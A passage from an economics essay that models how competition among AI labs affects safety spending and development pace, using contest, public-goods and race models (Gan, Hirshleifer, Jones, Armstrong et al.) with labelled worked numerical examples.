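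Two evenly matched labs both gain from the limit on capability spending, since each expects a payoff of 30 without it and about 45 with it. But each would exceed any limit below 15 if it expected the other to comply.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that labs can keep what they don't spend. If a lab in the same contest instead has a fixed stock of chips to divide, it puts three quarters into capability and one quarter into safety whatever its rival does, because that split maximizes its own strength. A rule that capped capability at half the stock would push the other half into safety, even if it made the contest more lopsided. The fixed-stock version better fits a large lab's compute within a given year.

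Multiplying the efforts also means that a lab with no safety effort would win no customers, which is unrealistic for most AI products. If the efforts were added instead, a lab could make up for poor safety with a more capable model, and might put no effort into safety.

*Dynamic Multiactivity Contests* (2010), by the same two economists, finds that rivals spend less in total if they can see each other's long-run efforts before choosing their short-run ones. Data centres are hard to hide, so labs may already know something about each other's long-run efforts, but much less about how each lab divides the chips inside.

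### Safety work that improves the product

All of these models treat safety and capability as separate kinds of effort, but some work is both. Training an AI system to follow instructions reliably may make it less dangerous and easier to sell. Gan also notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

The proportional rule can accommodate this. Suppose the prizes are again 6, 3 and 1, with r = 1, and each chip used for safety also does as much for capability as half a chip of capability research. Moving a chip from capability to safety then reduces capability progress by only half a chip's worth. Each lab moves to 50 percent for capability, 30 percent for deployment and 20 percent for safety. Its total progress on capability stays the same because, of every 100 chips, the 20 used for safety make up for the 10 moved out of capability research. If each safety chip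 did 80 percent as much for capability as a capability chip, safety would take half of the budget.

So competition can support a large safety share when safety work helps a lab compete. It also affects which safety work labs choose. If two safety projects help a lab's reputation equally but only one improves the product, the lab will put all its safety chips into that one. A lab that cares only about these prizes has no reason to study a danger that customers can't see, unless the work adds at least as much to capability as ordinary capability research would.

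## Safety as a front whose outcome everyone shares

A lab does have one reason to worry about dangers its customers can't see: a catastrophe could destroy everything that it and its rivals are competing for. A *shared danger* is a risk of catastrophe that harms every contestant, whoever causes it. A lab that reduces a shared danger protects all the others and can't charge them for it, whereas a lead in capability benefits only the lab that has it.

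Economists call something a public good if its supplier can't exclude anyone from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Participants in an international meeting in Venice put AI safety in this category, in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, because losing control of AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the knowledge from safety research tends to spread to everyone, but somebody has to supply the chips, money and skilled people it requires.

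Each lab can therefore hope to benefit from safety work that others pay for, which economists call *free riding*. States face the same temptation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages.

### Guns and butter

A model of AI safety needs both a shared outcome and a private prize. Economists who study conflict have long used models of this kind, in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over what both sides produce. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo, whose 1954 version had little influence. Jack Hirshleifer presented an early form of the modern model in 1988.

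In the simplest version, two sides have R units of resources each. A side can turn each unit into guns or butter. The winner of a ratio contest in guns, with decisiveness r, takes all the butter. In equilibrium, each side puts r/(r + 1) of its resources into guns. If r is 1 and each side has 100 units, both put 50 into guns, and each expects to end up with 50 units of butter. If neither had armed, each could have had 100. If r is 0.5, each side puts a third of its resources into guns and expects about 67 units of butter.

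When the guns-and-butter model is applied to AI, safety corresponds to butter and capability to guns. Safety work by any lab makes it more likely that there will be something left to win, and capability work affects who wins it.

In the previous section's contests, sides with unequal budgets usually divided them in the same percentages, but here the poorer side spends a larger share on guns. Suppose one side has 100 units, the other has 60, and r is 1. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, both sides buy 40 guns, which is 40 percent of the richer side's budget and 67 percent of the poorer side's. Each then expects 40 units of butter. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith write in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side increases its advantage only if the conflict is decisive enough. If the model fits AI, the lab with less compute will put a smaller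 share of it into safety.

Being better at producing butter makes a side less likely to win. If two sides have 100 units of resources each but the first makes four times as much butter per unit, the first gives up more butter for every gun. It therefore makes 42 guns to its rival's 83 and wins only a third of the time. By the same reasoning, a lab that is unusually good at safety research would do more of it and fall behind in capability.

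In these models, rivals may cooperate even if they meet only once, as Skaperdas showed in *Cooperation, Conflict, And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (1992). Under the logit form, for example, neither side buys guns if spending its whole budget on them would give it less than about a 73 percent chance of beating an unarmed rival. The first gun would then reduce its owner's butter by more than the better odds are worth. Under the ratio form, the first gun wins everything from an unarmed rival, so both sides always arm.

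### A race with a shared danger

Guns are useful only for winning, whereas a more capable AI is also worth more to the lab that wins with it. Adding this to the guns-and-butter model gives a simple race among N labs. (The race is an invented illustration, not a published result.) Every lab has the same stock of chips left after serving its customers. It puts a fraction s of that stock into safety and the other 1 − s into capability. Its payoff is the product of

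- the average safety share of all the labs, which represents the chance of avoiding a catastrophe,
- its own capability share to the power b, which represents the value of what it would win, and
- its chance of winning a ratio contest in capability with decisiveness r.

In symbols, lab i's payoff is

s̄ × (1 − sᵢ)ᵇ × (1 − sᵢ)ʳ / Σ(1 − sⱼ)ʳ,

where s̄ is the average safety share and the sum runs over all N labs.

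Suppose all the labs use the same share s, and one of them thinks about moving a sliver of its chips from capability to safety. For each unit it moves, the average safety share rises by a proportion of 1/(Ns), because this lab supplies only one Nth of the average. The value of the prize to this lab falls by b/(1 − s), and its chance of winning falls by r(N − 1)/(N(1 − s)). The lab has no reason to change its division when the gain equals the two losses:

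1/(Ns) = b/(1 − s) + r(N − 1)/(N(1 − s)).

Multiplying both sides by Ns(1 − s) gives 1 − s = s(Nb + r(N − 1)), and therefore

s = 1 / (1 + Nb + r(N − 1)).

This is the racing equilibrium. If the labs instead chose one share for everybody, the average would rise by the full 1/s and nobody's odds would change. They would set 1/s equal to b/(1 − s), which gives

s = 1 / (1 + b).

When b and r both equal 1, each of N labs puts 1/(2N) of its chips into safety at equilibrium. That is a quarter with two labs and a sixth with three, while the best common share is a half in both cases. With three labs, each gets only 56 percent of the payoff it would get if all three put in half.

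In this model, three labs would gain more than they do with the best common share if one worked only on capability, the other two worked only on safety, and all three shared the prize. But the two safety labs would have to trust the third completely, so a share that applies to every lab is the more useful benchmark for the joint optimum.

### Free riding and rivalry

Labs put less into safety than would be best for them jointly, for two separate reasons. The first is free riding, since each lab supplies all the resources for its own safety work but considers only its own share of the benefit. The second is rivalry, since a lab that moves chips to safety work becomes less competitive with the others.

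Setting r to zero isolates the effect of free riding, because each lab then wins a third of the time whatever it does. The equilibrium share spent on safety rises only from a sixth to a quarter. Ending the contest would therefore still leave the three labs with half as much safety as they would choose together.

To see rivalry alone, suppose each lab acts as if the chance of avoiding a catastrophe were equal to its own safety share. It then counts the full benefit of its safety work, and the equilibrium share is

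s = 1 / (1 + b + r(N − 1)/N),

which is 3/8 for three labs.

How much of the shortfall each cause explains depends on which one is removed first. Removing rivalry closes a quarter of the gap between a sixth and a half if it is done first, and three eighths if it is done after free riding is removed. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the benefit of safety will give up safety for a third of the competitive gain it would otherwise require.

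Gan finds the same interaction in a race over speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra danger when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. The invented race isn't enough to determine which cause matters more for real labs, because the answer changes with b and r. It does show that a policy aimed at only one cause can leave much of the shortfall in place.

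Immediate publication of every capability finding would remove both causes in Gan's model, and it does so here too. If all labs work with the group's average capability, none can get ahead. A lab that moves chips from safety to capability then spreads the benefit among all N labs, just as it spreads the harm. Benefit and harm are back in proportion, and the equilibrium share is a half. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

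### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Using the average safety share assumes that a chip spent on safety helps equally wherever it is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, questioned this assumption for public goods in general. Economists had usually measured a public good by adding up everyone's contributions. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the result instead (the weakest-link rule), as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In other cases only the largest contribution counts (the best-shot rule), as when any one person's success is enough for the whole community.

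Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply a public good much less severely under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are summed, and more severely under the best-shot rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute one after another under the different rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

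Changing the rule makes a large difference to the three-lab race. The table again sets b and r to 1.

| Whose safety determines the danger | Equilibrium safety share | Best common share |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all three labs | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| The least safe lab | any common share up to 3/8 | 1/2 |
| The safest lab | 0.36 for one lab, 0 for the others | 1/2 |
| The winner | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Each lab separately, since any one could cause a catastrophe | 3/8 | 3/4 |

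If the danger depends only on the least safe lab, a lab that raises its safety share alone does not reduce it, because the others are still as unsafe as before. A lab that cuts its share lowers everyone's chance of survival, including its own, by the full effect of the cut. At any common share up to 3/8, that loss is at least as large as what the lab would gain in the contest. All three labs prefer 3/8 to anything lower, but they can get stuck at 10 percent if each expects the others to stay there.

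The kind of agreement the labs need therefore changes at 3/8. To move from 10 percent to 3/8, each lab only has to believe that the others will move too, and once they have all moved, none gains by going back. To move from 3/8 to a half, they also need someone to enforce the agreement, because each lab would gain by breaking it. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish problems where individual and collective interests converge from those where they diverge, and note that the first kind is easier to solve.

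Labs may struggle to form this belief, because they don't know how costly safety is for their rivals. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies a weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own costs. Even when the participants start out alike, the game has several equilibria, and the best is still inefficient.

Under the best-shot rule, the labs can't all do the same amount of safety work, since each would rather stop and rely on the others. In equilibrium, one lab puts about 36 percent of its chips into safety and the other two put in none. That lab's payoff is only about 40 percent of each rival's, so each lab would prefer that another do the safety work. If they could share the prize, they would do best to have one lab work on safety full time while the others worked on capability.

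When only the winner's safety matters, labs stop free riding. A lab gets nothing if it loses, so it cares about the danger only if it wins, and in that case the danger depends on its own work. Rivalry is then the only reason the share is 3/8 instead of 1/2.

The last row has the same equilibrium share but a much larger shortfall. Each lab's safety share is now its chance of not causing a catastrophe, and everyone survives only if all three labs avoid one. If each lab's share is 1/2, the chance of survival is 1/8. The labs would jointly choose a share of 3/4, but each considers only its own payoff, so the equilibrium share is 3/8.

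### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse of AI is closest to a weakest-link problem. Criminals can choose which model to use, so three well-guarded models offer little protection if a fourth is poorly guarded. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to AI in general, because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone, and they compare it to disease control. For misuse, though, a model can be the weakest link only if it is capable enough to help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon.

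Accidents fit the last row of the table better, because every lab that trains or runs a dangerous model adds its own chance of disaster. This is the main case in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which multiplies together each developer's chance of not causing a disaster and assumes that a disaster harms all of them. Gan similarly counts the danger from every lab's frontier. One lab's care helps, but it can't make up for carelessness at another.

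Loss of control is harder to classify, because people disagree about how it would happen. If the first lab to build a superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, only that lab's safety matters. Jensen and colleagues examine this as their alternative case. Work that follows the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), usually makes the same assumption. In that model, each lab can cut safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. But if the runner-up finishes its own superintelligence six months later and loses control of it, each lab is a separate source of danger.

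A method that reliably solved the alignment problem would be a best shot, since one discovery could serve every lab. Blomquist and colleagues use the same category for fundamental advances in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. But labs also have to adopt the methods that are discovered. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to adopt them.

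So a lab's safety share goes to both safety research and putting that research into practice. Research can follow the best-shot rule, while applying its results follows the weakest-link rule or depends on each lab separately. Labs could then neglect research because they hope a rival will do it, and neglect precautions because precautions slow them down. A single figure for safety spending would not show which of these was happening.

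### The premises of the underinvestment argument

One argument is that competition produces too little safety. A lab has a fixed budget and can't use the same chip for both safety and capability. A catastrophe would harm every lab, whereas the prize for capability goes to whichever lab is ahead. A lab that works on safety therefore gives up chips and loses ground to its rivals, but gets only part of the benefit. As a result, each lab does less safety work than all the labs would choose together.

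*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that researchers writing on the subject largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible. Each of the four premises is still open to a serious objection.

A lab's budget is fixed only in the short run, and a race might attract so much investment that safety work grows even as its share falls. In Jensen and colleagues' model, labs can buy as much compute as they like and divide it between performance and safety. Whether more compute makes identical labs safer depends on how fast safety work becomes harder as models improve. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and a lab doubles the compute it uses for each. If a 1 percent gain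 in performance lowers safety by half a percent, the lab's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent. If the same gain lowers safety by 2 percent, the odds worsen by 29 percent.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce resource will be the human time needed to check what AI systems do, so compute may also be the wrong budget to look at. In their account, the assumption of a fixed budget still holds, but for people rather than hardware, because a lab can't add experienced checkers as fast as it can rent chips.

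The second premise is that safety and capability compete for the same chips, but much safety work serves both. Blomquist and colleagues list alignment research and ways of overseeing very capable systems among the areas most closely tied to capability. Monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability.

When safety work also improves capability, labs spend more on safety, but the best level of safety spending rises too. Suppose each safety chip in the three-lab race also does half as much for capability as a capability chip. The equilibrium share of the budget spent on safety doubles from a sixth to a third, and the best common share doubles from a half to the whole budget. The labs therefore still do only a third of the safety work they would choose together. The gap begins to close only if a safety chip does more than half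 as much for capability as a capability chip, and it vanishes at five sixths. The argument is therefore strongest for safety work that adds little to the product, such as monitoring and testing.

*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more radical objection to the same premise, arguing that safety measures are actively dangerous under certain assumptions. If AI will eventually fail whatever anyone does, precautions that postpone the failure give systems time to become more powerful, which makes the failure worse. This conclusion depends on the failure being inevitable, whereas the three-lab race assumes that safety work can prevent it altogether.

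A lab may bear much of the harm from its own accidents, since it could face lawsuits, lose customers and have to withdraw its product while its rivals carry on. In the extreme case, where each lab suffers only from its own carelessness, free riding disappears and the equilibrium share for three labs rises to 3/8. Making labs pay fully for the harm they cause would therefore remove more than half of the shortfall in this example, and the rest would remain because of rivalry. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite tendency, with companies that deploy unchecked AI agents keeping the gains and spreading the risk to everyone else. The example also assumes that a catastrophe wipes out a lab's whole payoff, but a lab may already have earned and paid out substantial revenue by then.

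The prize for capability may also depend on safety, since customers pay for both. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that labs have some profit motive to build safe systems if the market demands them or if labs fear costly regulation. Catalini and colleagues go further and predict that the ability to check and vouch for AI output will increasingly be a company's most defensible advantage.

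Demand for safety would have to be very strong to close the gap. Suppose a lab's strength in the contest is its capability share multiplied by its safety share to the power q. When q is zero, each of the three labs again puts a sixth of its resources into safety. If customers care about safety as much as capability, so that q is 1, the share rises to 3/8. It reaches the joint optimum of a half only when q is 2, so that a 1 percent increase in safety does as much to win the contest as a 2 percent increase in capability. If q were higher than 2, competition would lead the labs to put more into safety than they would choose together.

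Customers can reward only the safety they can check. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking AI's work to fall much more slowly than the cost of having AI do it. A reputation for safety would then depend more and more on what is easy to demonstrate.

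## Too little compared with what, and by how much

In the three-lab race, each lab choosing alone puts into safety a sixth of the chips it has left after serving its customers. All three would be better off if each put in half. "Too little" here means less than this joint optimum. Labs can also fall short of the social optimum, which counts people outside the labs too. The two benchmarks can be far apart, so it matters which one people mean when they say that labs underinvest in safety.

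### Best for the labs, but not for everyone

Suppose the three labs all use the same safety share, s, which is again their chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Their joint payoff is 100 × s(1 − s), and customers gain as much from the AI as the labs do. Everyone else gains nothing from it but would lose 100 in a catastrophe, so a chance s of avoiding one is worth 100s to them. (These figures are invented too.)

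| Safety share of each lab | Labs | Customers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, if each lab chooses alone | 13.9 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 44.4 |
| 1/2, the joint optimum | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 3/4, the social optimum | 18.75 | 18.75 | 75 | 112.5 |

If the labs all agreed to put half their resources into safety, they would get the highest payoff that any common share allows, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising the share to three quarters would reduce their payoff by a quarter, and the benefit would go to people who have no part in the decision. The labs would therefore agree to no more than a half, however well they could enforce the agreement.

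Real harms often fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people shown in fake intimate images, who suffer harms that the AI company doesn't. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise count only their own lost profits, and a slower pace would be easier to sustain if they gave any weight to other people's losses.

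Labels in this literature can be misleading. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a leading developer's decision to deploy with that of a "social planner", who counts the cost of ruin once for each of the two players but not for anyone outside the race. The planner's choice is therefore a joint optimum for the two players, which may differ from the optimum for society.

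Competition can even push safety spending above the joint optimum while leaving it below the social one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, not catastrophes. It assumes that one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and that both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a firm that makes its model safer lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. As a result, the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

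Suppose there are three firms, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the provider does no extra safety training, and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety data. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the firms use 29 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry, but 9 percent less than would be best if consumers' gains from the products also counted. If the products are much more alike, at 0.9, the firms exceed both benchmarks. But even Tsoy's welfare measure omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. The provider may invest less than either benchmark, because the firms' fees don't fully reward it for making the model safer.

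The social optimum also depends on who counts, and it need not be slower or more cautious than what the labs would choose together. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average, and with it Bostrom supposes they might have 1,400. Launching at once then lengthens their expected lives as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

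(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 percent. Waiting for safer methods is often better still, but in most of the cases Bostrom examines the best delay is no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a very different conclusion. It models a planner who acts for humanity as a whole and is realistically risk-averse. This planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The result reverses only if there is no limit to how good life can become, because a good enough future can then outweigh a large chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner disagree with Bostrom mainly about delay, since safety work that caused no delay would also help the people in his calculation.

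### What the next chip would achieve

Under any of these benchmarks, a lab underinvests in safety if moving one more chip to safety would do more good than leaving it where it is. We can't tell whether that is true just from knowing that the lab spends, say, 5 percent of its compute on safety.

The first chips a lab assigns to safety can contribute much more than later ones. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning would happen without dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Under these assumptions, going from nothing to 5 percent of the lab's compute doubles the speed of learning, and a second increase of the same size requires another 15 percent of its compute.

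Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the test to society as a whole. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual income per head. In Jones's central case, AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. That figure counts only people now alive, and it rises to 29.5 percent if future generations count as one additional population the size of today's.

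According to Jones's approximate formula, the first dollar spent in the central case buys about three dollars' worth of expected life. If spending were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how far money could reduce it. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of national income but was zero in a third of the simulations.

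More effective safety work doesn't always justify more spending. The best amount is 7.2 percent of national income if spending a year's income on it would remove a fifth of the removable risk, 15.8 percent if it would remove half, and 12.5 percent if it would remove four fifths. A small budget may be right because safety work hardly helps, or because it helps so much that a little is enough.

These are shares of national income, so they can't be compared directly with a lab's 5 percent of compute. But Jones told Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026), and Growiec and Prettner also find an "alarming underinvestment". Both conclusions depend on how much another dollar would reduce the danger, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this.

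### Gan's race, step by step

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the gap between the racing equilibrium and a joint optimum. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps its safety share at 5 percent of its compute, picks one capability share, x, for the whole period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

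Capability research speeds up as models improve, because the models help with it, but quadrupling its compute only doubles its speed. Compute also doubles every six months, so a lab that cuts x does its later work with more chips. The cut therefore delays the lab's arrival by less than one might expect.

The *hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Gan defines catastrophe as a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. The hazard at each moment is

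[h(F) + g(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the model's capability, and h(F) is the danger from such a model existing, which accumulates every month. The term with g(F) is the danger of training a model stronger than any before it, which depends on how fast capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the 5 percent safety share, a year of research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger of every later model by almost two thirds. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent.

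Slowing down reduces the hazard because each new model arrives when people know more about safety, but it also raises the hazard because the world spends longer with every dangerous model. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the *value of a month*, written V. When labs put half their compute into capability research, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is roughly 0.083. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

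The labs also compete for a commercial prize under the logit rule. If three labs finish at dates T₁, T₂ and T₃, the chance that the first lab wins is

e^(−kT₁) / (e^(−kT₁) + e^(−kT₂) + e^(−kT₃)),

where k, the decisiveness of the contest, is again about 0.075 per month. Each lab also has a business worth B, which it keeps whether or not it wins, and the prize is worth 3B. With three labs, the prize is half of everything at stake, so its share of the stakes, p, is 0.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of it for everyone. Finally, the labs discount later rewards at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. (In this model r has nothing to do with the decisiveness of a ratio contest.)

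Suppose the three labs are level and one considers finishing a month later. Discounting would reduce its payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, which, with a prize of 3B and an expected total of 2B, would reduce its payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. The delay would make the lab's own models less dangerous, but they account for only a third of the industry's danger, so its chance of surviving to collect anything would improve by only about a third of V. The lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means V must be at least 8.25 percent, a figure Gan rounds to 8.3.

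For any number of labs, N, a racing lab accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

Under a common rule, the month costs no lab its odds of winning, and the labs count the whole reduction in danger, so the condition is simply

V ≥ r.

With three labs, a racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in exchange for a month as the group would.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table gives the results for three labs. Its two middle rows each remove one reason for racing and leave the other in place. (The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

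| Situation | Smallest V that justifies a month's delay | Share of all compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
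| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab can reach the end of the period on 0.06 percent of its compute only because that compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, its compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06 percent of it is about three times what a racing lab devoted to capability research at the start. The result therefore depends on labs continuing to buy chips at the same rate for nearly six years while using almost none of them to build better models. If a common rule could delay completion by no more than a year, for instance because a foreign rival would otherwise catch up, the best research share would be 7.7 percent. Takeoff would last 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

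More productive safety research would justify a faster pace under the common rule, much as it can justify less spending in Jones's model. If labs learned 25 percent more from each month of safety work, the best common research share would rise from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still fall slightly.

The common rule is also optimal only for the labs as a group, and only among cases where every lab uses the same share. Suppose a catastrophe would also destroy things outside the labs worth as much as everything the labs have at stake. Someone who counted those losses would accept a month of delay for about half the reduction in danger that the labs require. Someone who counted what patients and customers lose by waiting would require a larger reduction. The 69 months therefore can't show what pace would be best for society.

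### Splitting the gap between rivalry and shared danger

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of the extra risk comes from rivalry, and how much from each lab ignoring most of the danger it creates for the others?

The share of the gap attributed to rivalry depends on which cause is removed first. If speed first stops affecting who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead first starts to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing rivalry then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaging the two shares gives the 65 percent mentioned earlier.

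The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, as they did in the simpler three-lab race. The prize adds 2.5 percent to the hurdle for a month's delay if a lab counts all the danger it adds, but 7.5 percent if it counts only a third of that danger. Part of the racing therefore comes from the two causes acting together, and taking the average is a convention for dividing that part between them.

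Rivalry explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule if the danger at full speed is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and again assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research. The gap shrinks to 21 points. Rivalry accounts for 69 percent of it if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, an average of 44 percent.

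The lower share follows from how Gan fits k to the assumed research share. Labs that accept a 75 percent risk and still race must have a strong reason to do so, so k must be large. At 25 percent, discounting and the neglected danger to others explain almost half of the hurdle, and k is about 0.01 per month instead of 0.075. A one-year lead would then multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the main case. These values imply very different AI markets, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

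### Assumed inputs

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for US regulation from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also bases the productivity of safety research on this example. The group supposes that a cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the danger from 75 to about 40 percent, and Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would do the same. The 50 percent research share is Gan's own assumption, so the model doesn't predict that labs race at that speed.

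Moderate changes to these inputs can produce very different races. If the contest is half as decisive, racing labs put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they put in all but the 5 percent for safety, and the risk is 81 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of k makes labs choose a 50 percent research share, because discounting and the neglected danger alone would push them above it. Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they are a reason to treat 75 percent as the top of a range.

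The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time and reset k to keep labs racing, removing rivalry first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. But the more than 800-fold difference between research shares of 50 and 0.06 percent is not an estimate of how far real labs are from their joint optimum.

### A shortfall of pace

Because the safety share is fixed, the compute that the common rule takes from capability research goes to customers, who end up with almost 95 percent. The risk falls because the same safety share has longer to work. After 18 months, safety knowledge has cut the danger of the most capable model to about 21 percent of what it would otherwise be, and after 69 months to less than half of one percent.

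The model therefore measures how much too fast labs go, but can't show whether 5 percent is too small a share for safety. Gan fixes that share because the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers. A lab free to choose its share would lose nothing by moving all its customers' compute into safety research. Real labs need that revenue, so a model of how they choose their safety share would have to include it.

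Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* estimates how much a larger safety share could reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying any new capability. In its scenario, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety in a single lab, mostly early in the takeoff period, and leaves capability research unchanged. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the services they would have received during takeoff. Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous case.

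## Number of rivals, size of budgets and closeness of the race

Gan's race has three labs only because the worked example it is based on has three. With two or four labs, the same formulas give a very different pace. An early mathematical model of an AI race covered how the number of competitors affects safety. Later models give conflicting results, partly because they use different assumptions about what a new lab adds to the race.

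### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

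The team with the highest score wins everything, however small its lead. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, e is 1, and the best team is 0.1 ahead. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could choose slightly less than 0.4 and win, which would give it almost a 40 percent chance of success instead of none. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, because the runner-up would then have to give up every precaution to catch up. The leader then wins, but with a 90 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

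Extra teams make a close finish more likely, because the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas imply when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the 42 percent to 23 percent. Teams that know nothing are the safest, because cutting safety slightly gains each of them only a little.

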